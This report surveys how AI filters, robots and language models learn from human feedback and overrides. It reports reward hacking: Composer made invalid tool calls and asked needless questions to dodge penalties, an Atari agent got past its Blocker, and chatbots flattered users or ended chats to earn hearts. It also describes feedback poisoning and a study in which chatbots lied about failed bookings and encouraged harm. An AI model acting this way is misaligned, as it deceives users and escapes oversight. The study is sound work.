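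The mix of traffic also affects which errors matter most. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) describe a filter at Uber that checks messages to and from customer-facing agents against a list of permitted purposes. They tested it on 2,000 messages, about half of them legitimate. Adding a list of prohibited purposes reduced wrong approvals from 47 to 20 but increased wrong blocks from 36 to 82, which is fewer than two extra wrong blocks for each wrong approval avoided. If only 1% of real messages were illegitimate and the error rates stayed the same, there would be about 170 extra wrong blocks for each wrong approval avoided.

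### What real reports would be like

LiSA's results with wrong reports are less reassuring than they look. The researchers took cases that the filter had got wrong and randomly reversed some of the labels. Because there are only two possible labels, each reversed label matched the filter's mistaken decision. The false reports therefore reinforced existing mistakes. The test included no false reports about correct decisions, such as an employee's complaint about a block that had rightly stopped a leak.

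Nguyen and colleagues used more realistic feedback in this respect. They revealed the labels of a random half of all cases, including ones the filter had judged correctly, and reversed 10% of those labels. This may partly explain why LiSA did worse there. When they revealed only 5% of the labels, all correct, LiSA scored 0.74 and VEPA 0.79, so both systems could still learn something from a small random sample.

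Real reports are not a random sample of the filter's errors, so they can mislead LiSA even when they are all true. Suppose the broker's filter wrongly blocks ten messages in a day and wrongly allows ten. Staff report nine of the blocks, which hold up their work, but only one of the leaks. Under LiSA's initial count, every new permissive rule starts with nine supporting cases and one contradicting case, for a confidence of 0.64, while every new restrictive rule starts with the reverse, for a confidence of 0.03. The filter would begin using the permissive rules the next day, and because staff rarely report leaks, it would receive few contradicting cases to correct them.

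The confidence score also assumes reports are independent, so five reports from one annoyed team count as much as five from people in different offices.

Some people coordinate false reports. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes at least four large campaigns between late November 2017 and early 2018 in which spammers tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Systems that train on users' votes are open to similar attacks, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, show that one user's votes can change such a model for everyone. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, comparing the new filter with the old one on the same traffic, and requiring the new filter to pass a fixed set of curated cases before release. The broker could add all three protections to LiSA without changing how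 it writes rules.

Nguyen and colleagues tried a mild version of a targeted attack. They corrupted 10% of the feedback on prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent reads. VEPA scored 0.83 and LiSA 0.78, each two or three points lower than with clean feedback. But these scores cover every kind of case, and performance could have dropped more on prompt injections, the attack's target.

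### Filters that companies update from production cases

Uber's guardrail also keeps its model fixed and changes only written rules, but production errors never change those rules automatically. Developers or security analysts periodically review misclassified messages and decide whether each reflects a new attack, a product change or a legitimate request missing from the list of permitted purposes.

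The company finds the filter's errors by having a stronger model judge production messages without seeing the filter's decisions, rather than by relying on complaints. People then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, since the agreements can include leaks that nobody reported. The broker could also correct much of the bias in its own reports by having someone check a random sample of the emails its filter allowed.

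Next, a program proposes changes to a draft of the rules. Pal and colleagues keep the cases that inspired a change separate from those that test it, and they put near-duplicates and messages from the same attack campaign on the same side of the split. They also limit how many cases can come from one source. If the draft passes and a person approves it, it first runs in shadow mode, where it judges real messages without affecting them. It then applies to a limited share of traffic, and the company can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

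In the 2,000-message test, a general-purpose filter with only a description of the agent wrongly approved 25.0% of the messages it should have blocked. A list of permitted purposes reduced this to 9.9%, and one revision based on the errors reduced it to 4.7%. The filter blocked just under 4% of legitimate messages throughout. The revision used errors from the same test, but when Pal and colleagues used separate halves for revising and testing, wrong approvals still fell from 11.0% to 4.8%. The messages were mostly synthetic. In production, the company reports wrong approvals below 2% and wrong blocks below 1%, though it doesn't say how much of that is due to the reviews.

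Sangfor Technologies, a security company in China, retrains its filter instead. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a bank notices that the filter is letting through requests for help with gambling. Sangfor's security team confirms the problem and supplies at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training cases, half harmful and half harmless. The harmless cases include requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as requests for material that discourages gambling, so that the filter doesn't learn to block the whole subject.

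Ming and colleagues found that the old filter tends to err in one direction on a new threat. It missed most of the gambling requests but blocked almost two thirds of the harmless role-play prompts. For training, they keep every case that the old filter got wrong or was unsure about, and only some of the easy ones. When a retrained filter falls short, a further training stage penalises missed harms more heavily than wrong blocks. The filter's weights then reflect how much worse a missed harm is than a wrong block, whereas LiSA would account for this with a threshold.

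On the gambling cases, the F1 score for detecting harmful requests rose from 0.52 with the original filter to 0.99 after that round of training. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats and passed the other, an attack in a language with little training data, to the security team.

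Each update starts again from the base model and trains on all the cases collected so far, so the company can discard a bad update completely. But it can't remove a single lesson as easily as the broker could delete one of LiSA's rules. Sandoval and Topcu treat retraining as a last resort. They simulated 100 episodes in which a new type of harmful content appeared in the traffic. In 79 of them, updating the small correcting models was enough to restore performance within a fixed labelling budget.

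Nobody has compared LiSA directly with Uber's or Sangfor's approach. LiSA checks reports automatically, whereas both companies have a person confirm an error before the system learns from it. Ming and colleagues say they keep this step because it makes the system hard to poison. At a broker that receives a few reports a week, a compliance officer could read every one and catch biased or malicious reports that a formula based on counts can't detect. LiSA's automatic check is more useful where reports arrive faster than people can read them, but coordinated false reports are also easiest to hide in those systems.

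## How do robots and vehicles learn limits from a person who takes over?

Someone supervising a robot or a car has to act before it hits anything. The supervisor may block a movement, take the controls or push the machine in a better direction. Each is a kind of override, and its record can include what the machine was about to do and what the person did instead.

### Blocking catastrophes in video games

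Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a program could learn a human supervisor's job and then replace the supervisor. Their agents learned three Atari games by trial and error, which normally means discovering a catastrophe by causing it. The researchers defined one catastrophe for each game:

- in Pong, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen
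- in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers
- in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level

For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The software recorded each situation, the action the agent chose, and whether the researcher had blocked it. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and supervised the agent at normal speed for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

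Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With first the human and then the Blocker overseeing them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths still occurred, but the rate fell 50-fold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain by dying. If it died at the right moment, it replayed part of the first level, where points were easier to get. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed to detect the danger because this position looked so different from the others.

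The researchers then searched the 20,000 training frames for label noise, meaning errors in the feedback. They spent 20 minutes correcting labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The people who made those errors had designed the experiment and were watching every frame, so a bored safety driver would probably make more.

The agent had learned less than its clean record in Pong suggests. Even after mastering the game, it attempted a catastrophe in about one game in 100, and the Blocker stopped it. The attempts ended only when the researchers switched off further learning and made the agent always choose its top-rated action. They concluded that continued training kept overwriting what the agent had learned about avoiding catastrophes. A comparison agent that was penalized but not blocked never stopped causing them. The Blocker retained what the human had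 taught, and the agent still needed it as a guardrail.

Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per judgement × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each observation, and the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted only one in about 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A system that is already fairly safe gives its supervisor few chances to teach it, which is a serious problem for cars.

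All three catastrophes were also avoidable at the last moment, unlike many accidents. A player who loses a point in Pong may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames earlier, and blocking the final move would not reveal it.

### Separating the limit from the task

The Blocker copies a person's decisions. Another approach is to infer the limit that the person has in mind, which the robot can then apply when it plans. The robot already knows its task and chooses the plan with the highest task reward, subject to

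g(plan) ≤ 0

where g is a function that is positive for any plan that breaks the limit. The robot doesn't know g, so it starts with many candidates. Each thing the person does rules some of them out.

A limit is easier to reuse when it is kept separate from the task. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, model safety as a large penalty that everyone shares, added to goals that differ between people. If a plan has 100 steps and each step is worth between -1 and 1 point to any person, a penalty above 200 guarantees that everyone prefers every safe plan to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown learn from people's comparisons of plans, not from takeovers. In their experiments, a single learned score for both safety and goals ranked safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour. But when most of the data came from people with one particular goal, the score also favoured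 that goal, so a robot that used it in a new job would still favour the old goal.

People can show a robot a limit in several ways. Suppose a robot arm carries hot soup past a seated customer, who wants it to stay at least a certain distance away.

| What the person does | Example | What it suggests about the required distance |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the whole task | Guides the arm past at 50 cm | It is at most 50 cm |
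| Takes over for part of the task | Grabs the arm at 38 cm and moves it out to 45 cm | It is between 38 and 45 cm |
| Gives a directional correction | Says "further away" at 38 cm | It is more than 38 cm |

A demonstration may never come near the limit, because a skilled person stays well clear of it. Takeovers happen in situations that the robot handles badly. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) had a person demonstrate how to land a simulated drone, then supervise it and take over with a joystick when it went off course. The drone learned from both kinds of data. It landed more successfully than a drone trained on demonstrations alone with the same amount of human interaction, and it needed 32% less data on average. The study tested landing skill, so it doesn't show that the drone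 had learned a safety limit.

Directional corrections ask the least of the person, who needs to know which way is better but not by how much.

### Finding a distance with six corrections

Suppose the robot knows only that the customer's required distance is between 0 and 64 cm. The true figure is 41.5 cm. The robot always tries the middle of the remaining range, and the customer says whether it should be further away or could come closer.

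| Robot's distance | Correction | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 32 cm | Further | 32–64 cm |
| 48 cm | Closer | 32–48 cm |
| 40 cm | Further | 40–48 cm |
| 44 cm | Closer | 40–44 cm |
| 42 cm | Closer | 40–42 cm |
| 41 cm | Further | 41–42 cm |

Each correction halves the range, so six corrections reduce it from 64 cm to 64 / 2⁶ = 1 cm. If the robot then stays 42 cm away, it keeps to the limit and is at most 1 cm farther away than it needs to be.

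This works only if the customer corrects the robot in both directions. Most people would object to hot soup 32 cm away, but few would tell a robot at 48 cm that it could come closer. If the customer says nothing, the robot can leave its range unchanged and stay farther away than necessary, or it can treat the silence as approval, which would be a mistake if the customer was looking at the menu and didn't notice the distance.

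### Late, overcautious and inattentive supervisors

**A late takeover makes the learned limit too permissive.** Suppose the arm moves towards the customer at 20 cm per second and the supervisor needs half a second to react. The supervisor means to stop it 41.5 cm away but takes over at 31.5 cm. A learner that treats the point of takeover as the limit will come 10 cm too close. The error equals speed multiplied by delay, so for a car travelling at 30 metres per second, a one-second delay produces an error of 30 metres. A developer could correct for a typical reaction time, but the delay varies with the person and the situation.

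**An overcautious supervisor has the opposite effect.** In the six-step example, suppose a nervous supervisor says "further" at 48 cm. The range becomes 48–64 cm, which excludes the true figure. Even if every later correction is right, the robot tries 56, 52, 50 and 49 cm, is told "closer" each time, and ends with a range of 48–49 cm. The answer looks as precise as before but is about 7 cm too high. In a narrow restaurant, the robot might avoid a good route.

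Drivers can disagree about whether a takeover was needed. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla FSD 12.3.3 Drive Without Intervention … Almost* (2024), a driver testing Tesla's driver-assistance system describes taking over because the car's behaviour was uncomfortable, and accepts that others might call this unnecessary. The takeover is good evidence of that driver's discomfort, but weaker evidence that the car was about to do something dangerous.

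**An inattentive supervisor lets unsafe actions be labelled as safe.** Saunders and colleagues' software labelled every unblocked action as safe, so any catastrophic action the person missed would have taught the Blocker to allow it. Supervisors' attention lapses, as it does among people who approve permission requests, and the labels that result look the same as careful ones.

Learning methods differ in which of these errors they tolerate. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the robot a negative reward at the moment a person takes over. RLIF does not assume that the person's next movements are close to ideal, so a clumsy recovery does less harm. But if the mistake came much earlier than the takeover, the penalty starts too late.

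### From one distance to a whole region

Most limits involve more than one number. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, extend the halving method to limits with several unknown parts. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a robot plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first one and plans again. The limit in its plans is a weighted sum of features, such as functions of the robot's position, and the weights are unknown. The method keeps track of every combination of weights that is still possible:

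1. The robot chooses weights near the centre of the remaining region and plans its movements with them.
2. The person pushes the robot in some direction if the movement seems unsafe. Only the direction counts.
3. The software removes every combination of weights under which that push would have made the plan worse. It also removes those under which the robot had already passed the limit.
4. The robot continues with new weights from the centre of what is left.

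The person can also trigger an emergency stop, but this only resets the robot. The software doesn't learn from it.

Xie and colleagues prove that each correction removes at least a fraction 1/r of the remaining volume, where r is the number of unknown weights. (For a single weight, a cut through the middle simply halves the range.) Shrinking the volume from V₀ to V therefore takes at most

ln(V / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)

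corrections, rounded up. To shrink it a million-fold, the robot needs at most 20 corrections with two weights but up to 132 with ten. These are worst cases, and typical numbers can be lower.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions about the person and the robot:

- On average, corrections point in a direction that improves the plan, judged by the task and the person's true limit together.
- The person corrects the robot before it passes the limit. If the correction comes late, the software wrongly removes the true limit, because it assumes that the robot was still safe.
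- The chosen features can express the limit, and the starting region contains suitable weights.

The software can check the last assumption. If the starting region doesn't contain the right weights, the estimates drift towards its edge, and the software can report failure. The check would not catch the false boundary at 48 cm in the restaurant, because that boundary came from the nervous supervisor's correction and was not an edge of the starting range.

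Fifteen people at Arizona State University tried the method. In two simulated games, they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. They also pushed a real robot arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving past.

| Task | Trials | Successful | Average corrections in successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
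| Simulated arm | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

This is little human work compared with 4.5 hours of watching Atari, but the averages leave out failed trials. A simulated trial counted as a failure if it took more than 25 corrections or the person gave up. Xie and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to wrong corrections. In one drone trial, the person mistakenly pressed "up" at the start and could not correct the mistake afterwards. The method cannot restore a region it has removed, though Xie and colleagues suggest making the cuts less strict or filtering out suspicious corrections.

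Even the successful trials did not teach the drone a general limit. All its targets were higher than the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and the learned boundary was accurate there but wrong at the bottom. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone gives it a target below the gate, and they recommend more varied tasks during teaching. A supervisor satisfied with six good flights would have had no reason to suspect the error.

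### Penalising actions that had to be stopped

A robot can also learn from the bare fact that something stopped it. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use a backup controller that takes over when a proposed action is much riskier than what the backup would do. The comparison is

advantage = risk of the proposed action − risk of the backup's action

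Each risk is the estimated chance of reaching an unsafe state if the robot takes that action and the backup controls it afterward. The backup steps in when the difference between the risks exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the threshold is five percentage points. If turning carries a 10% risk of a crash and braking carries 2%, the backup brakes. If the car is already skidding and the risks are 92% and 90%, the backup leaves the agent in control, since taking over would hardly help. A rule based on total risk would stop every action in the second case, and the agent would learn nothing about which one was better.

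For training purposes, an intervention ends the run with a reward of −1. Ordinary steps give a reward between 0 and 1, so the agent receives a penalty and also loses any reward it could still have earned. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains it to avoid actions that trigger the backup. Wagener and colleagues prove that, if this training works well and the intervention rule meets certain conditions, the finished agent is almost as safe as the backup, even after the backup is removed. However, the agent never explores beyond the points where the backup steps in, so an overcautious rule can keep it from finding the best way to do its job.

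One easily overlooked condition is that the rule must allow at least one action in every situation. Otherwise the agent can reach a point where it will be stopped whatever it does, and going there may be worthwhile if it can collect enough reward on the way.

An experiment with a simulated running robot suggests that the choice of intervention rule affects whether a robot learns to stay safe without it. One rule intervened based on a simple prediction of the height of part of the robot's body. The robot broke no safety limits during training, but it was consistently unsafe once the researchers removed the rule. They think the rule probably left the robot without an allowed action in some situations. When the robot trained with a rule that planned several steps ahead, it remained safe after they removed the rule.

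These experiments used automatic interveners, and a person would intervene less consistently. But the result applies to human supervision too, because a robot that has learned to rely on being stopped can still have a spotless record under a supervisor. Someone has to test the robot without the supervisor, preferably in a simulator first.

### When a model supplies the corrections

Some recent robots get much of their feedback from other programs. In *UniIntervene++*, from October 2026, a learned agent decides when to intervene, what to do and when to hand control back, while a person remains only as a safety backstop. This reduces the person's work, but the timing of interventions then depends on what the agent has learned about danger, which may differ from what a person would object to.

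*A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning with an Explicit Constraint Space* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that keeps a growing library of written safety rules for handling objects on a table. For each task, one model selects the rules that apply and another writes a plan. A third model, the Inspector, checks the plan and either passes it or supplies a corrected set of rules. When the robot had to put a roll of tape on a shelf, the safer plan was to move a pair of scissors out of the way first.

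When the Inspector finds a rule that the library lacks, another model reviews the correction. If it approves, the system adds the rule to the library and uses the correction to retrain the rule selector and the Inspector. The system calls a person for help only after three plans have failed inspection.

People labelled which rules applied in the test scenes and judged whether the final plans were safe and complete, but they did not supply the corrections the system learned from during use. The experiment therefore tests whether a robot can learn from a model's feedback. It can't show whether a robot would learn the same rules from human takeovers.

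The results are also mixed. The system worked through 50 scenes in groups of ten, learning after each group. People approved its plans for three scenes in the first group, then four, two, two and five. Because the groups were small and some were harder than others, this is weak evidence of improvement. The system selected only 23% of the applicable rules in the last group, down from 46% in the third, so better rule selection doesn't explain the higher approval rate.

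In a separate test, the Inspector correctly passed or failed plans in 90% to 98% of cases, depending on the underlying model. But when it correctly failed a plan, its full correction matched the expected one in only 35% to 67% of cases. Like people, models seem to be better at recognising a bad plan than at specifying exactly what should replace it. A human reviewer could therefore help most by checking new rules before the robot starts using them.

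### Do drivers' takeovers train cars?

The evidence about Tesla's system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), stops short of showing that the company trains its software on every takeover.

The electric-vehicle news site Electrek reports that Tesla tracks the distance between disengagements, the occasions when the system stops driving, but doesn't publish the data. According to Electrek, Tesla said that version 13 would bring a five- to six-fold improvement over version 12.5 in miles between "necessary interventions". But data collected from drivers showed an increase from 183 to 489 miles, or about 2.7-fold. Both figures depend on someone deciding which takeovers were necessary, a judgement that the CleanTechnica driver found hard to make.

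People also help train the system by reviewing recordings after the event. *Tesla FSD is so good its trainers won't ride in it* (Weisberger, 2026) relays Reuters interviews with nine former Tesla data labelers, who reviewed driving footage to help teach the system what not to do. This account doesn't establish that a driver's takeover determined which footage the labelers saw or how they labeled it.

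A Tesla patent describes another way to choose training data. According to Nebula's *Tesla patents system to pick which car sensor data helps*, a second neural network responds when the car's main network can't confidently classify a situation. The system's own uncertainty triggers this response, so a confident mistake might not trigger it, even if a driver corrected the mistake. The patent doesn't show that Tesla uses the method.

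Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of safety data that includes tests on fixed routes in six European cities, describes its statistical comparisons as observational associations, not causal estimates. The page also lists neural network learning first among incompatibilities with a United Nations regulation, R171. This confirms that learning is part of how the system works, but not that the system learns from takeovers, since it could learn from ordinary driving alone.

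None of this rules out training on takeovers, and Tesla may well do it. To show that such training works, a company would have to explain how takeovers enter the training data and then test the new software in the situations where drivers had stepped in. A longer average distance between takeovers isn't enough, because it could also come from easier roads or drivers becoming slower to intervene.

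## What happens when live feedback changes the model itself?

Tesla hasn't published enough to show whether drivers' takeovers train its cars. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, says it trains its coding model, Composer, on developers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that these reactions change the model's weights as often as every five hours. Each change affects everyone who uses the model, and a faulty lesson is harder to remove than a stored rule.

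### From a kept edit to new weights

"RL" stands for reinforcement learning, the training by trial and score described earlier. Each cycle at Cursor has five steps:

1. The company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from developers' sessions with the current version.
2. Software converts the developers' reactions into reward signals.
3. A training program adjusts all the weights so that well-scored behaviour becomes more likely.
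4. The company runs the new version through its test suites to check that nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes to users, and their reactions feed the next cycle.

Cursor hasn't published Composer's reward formula, but its autocomplete model, Tab, shows how such a score works. Tab predicts a developer's next edit and may display it as a suggestion. In the simplified example that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

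0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. After training of this kind, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), while the number of unwanted ones fell.

Tab's weights change according to a rule called the policy gradient. In simplified form,

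change in weights ∝ reward × ∇ log π(action | situation)

where π is the probability that the model gives to an action, and ∇ log π is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. A positive reward makes the action more likely, a negative reward makes it less likely, and a reward of zero has no effect. The rule assumes that the current model chose the action. Once the weights have changed, reactions to the old version no longer fit, which is why Cursor tries to complete each cycle within hours.

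Cursor ran an A/B test of an improved version of Composer 1.5, giving different groups of users different versions. Edits stayed in the developers' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Responses also came 10.3% faster.

These results measure usefulness, not safety. A developer who doesn't notice a security hole in an edit may keep the edit and has no reason to complain. Cursor's pre-release tests could catch the hole only if someone had written a test for it.

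### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues describe two examples in Composer.

Cursor's model Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those calls were never penalised. The update rule could produce this behaviour even though nobody rewarded invalid calls. Penalties made valid attempts at hard tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, other actions had to become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Human review has a similar gap when actions go unreviewed, but here the model's own behaviour determined which cases went unscored.

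Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, so the change could have looked like an improvement at first. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

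The questions looked like caution, but the "risk" that the model was avoiding was the risk of a bad score. Tab's simple reward shows the difference, if a question earns 0 and the acceptance rates are invented:

| Possible edit | Chance of acceptance | Possible harm | Expected reward for editing | What the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a folder of old records | 95% | Loss of data that someone needs later | 0.70 | Deleting without asking |
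| Rename a variable in an unusual style | 15% | Almost none | −0.10 | Asking first |

A careful programmer would do the reverse. The reward would match the danger only if developers reliably rejected dangerous edits, but Anthropic's testers stopped just 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Someone who watched only for harmful edits might still conclude that Composer had become safer, because it was making fewer edits of every kind. Overrides would fall too. A better test would use pairs of requests that developers are equally likely to reject but that differ in how much harm they could do. A cautious model would ask more often about the request that could do more harm, and its next action would depend on the answer.

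### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

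In an early assessment, the company wrote that each change "may have played a part". It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen stored memories of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. The episode therefore doesn't show what the thumbs signal would have done on its own.

OpenAI's standard tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the model.

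The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a later, less forgiving account from The New York Times. A version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team in charge of the model's tone judged it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management released it anyway. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to users' behaviour than to its own staff's judgement.

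OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, staff quickly reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then changed how it reviews launches. It promised to:

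- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before release
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help with flattery that people tire of. But return visits already measure something longer-term than a click, and according to the Times, they were the measure that favoured HH.

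Restoring the old version did not end the problem either. The Decoder reports that the March version also had sycophancy problems. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), which reprints the Times investigation, says that OpenAI's leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Since the warning signs began before the April update, that update can't be the whole explanation.

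### How training amplifies a small preference

Researchers already knew that human preferences could favour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preference often favoured well-written sycophantic answers over more accurate ones. More recent experiments with people found similar preferences. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

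A modest preference of this kind can have a large effect once training optimises for it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training that maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. In the ideal case, such training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. β (beta) sets how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

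Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its answers, and the reward model scores agreement one point above correction. After training, the share of agreement is

0.2e^β / (0.2e^β + 0.8)

This gives 40% when β is 1 and 65% when β is 2. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach 3% when β is 1, so the risk is much lower for a model that rarely agrees to begin with.

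Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement just enough to stop it from increasing. A penalty of one point would keep the share at 20% in this example. In practice, someone must first identify which beliefs are false, or the penalty will also discourage the model from agreeing with people who are right. Reward gaps in favour of agreement were common in their experiments, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

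### How much must safety count?

A developer can also score safety separately, but whether this changes the model depends on the weight of that score. Suppose the insurance broker's chatbot has two possible replies when customers ask whether their policy covers flood damage:

- Reply A is "Yes, you're covered." It pleases 90% of raters and harms 5% of users, who don't buy extra cover and later discover an exclusion.
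- Reply B explains the exclusion and asks the customer to check. It pleases 80% and harms 1%.

If the reward is the approval rate alone, A wins. The harmed customers may even have given it a thumbs-up, because they rated it months before the flood. Now let the score be

approval rate − w × harm rate

where w is the weight on safety.

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|
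| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.79 | A |
| 2.5 | 0.775 | 0.775 | Neither |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | B |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |

Reply A pleases ten more customers in every hundred than the alternative but harms four more, so it scores higher unless the weight on harm is above 10 / 4 = 2.5. A weight of 1 makes harming a customer count the same as failing to please one, so the broker would train its chatbot to give the worse answer despite having a safety score.

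The safety score must also detect the harm. If it detects only 60% of harmful cases, the measured difference between the replies shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, and w must exceed about 4.2. If it detects none of them, no weight will help. Another option is to rule out any reply that exceeds a fixed limit on harm, however popular it is, but this also depends on detection.

Meta tried several weights with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether someone would give a chatbot's message a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts:

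| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both trained versions. The reward model for Love reactions sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly when a chatbot refuses a request. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, but this barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to compensate.

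The increase in "bye" was reward hacking. People often gave a heart to a friendly farewell, so the most heavily trained version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Meta's reward pushed its chatbot to ask too few questions, while Cursor's pushed its model to ask too many, because neither reward depended on whether a question was needed.

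Love reactions were also very rare. They appeared on about 0.1% of messages, so a 28% increase means about 28 more reactions per 100,000 messages. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an answer that pleases the user may not be a good one.

### Harmful behaviour aimed at the people who reward it

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such training could go. The researchers took small models that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained them on the equivalent of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models.

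In one setting, people asked a chatbot to book travel, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement.

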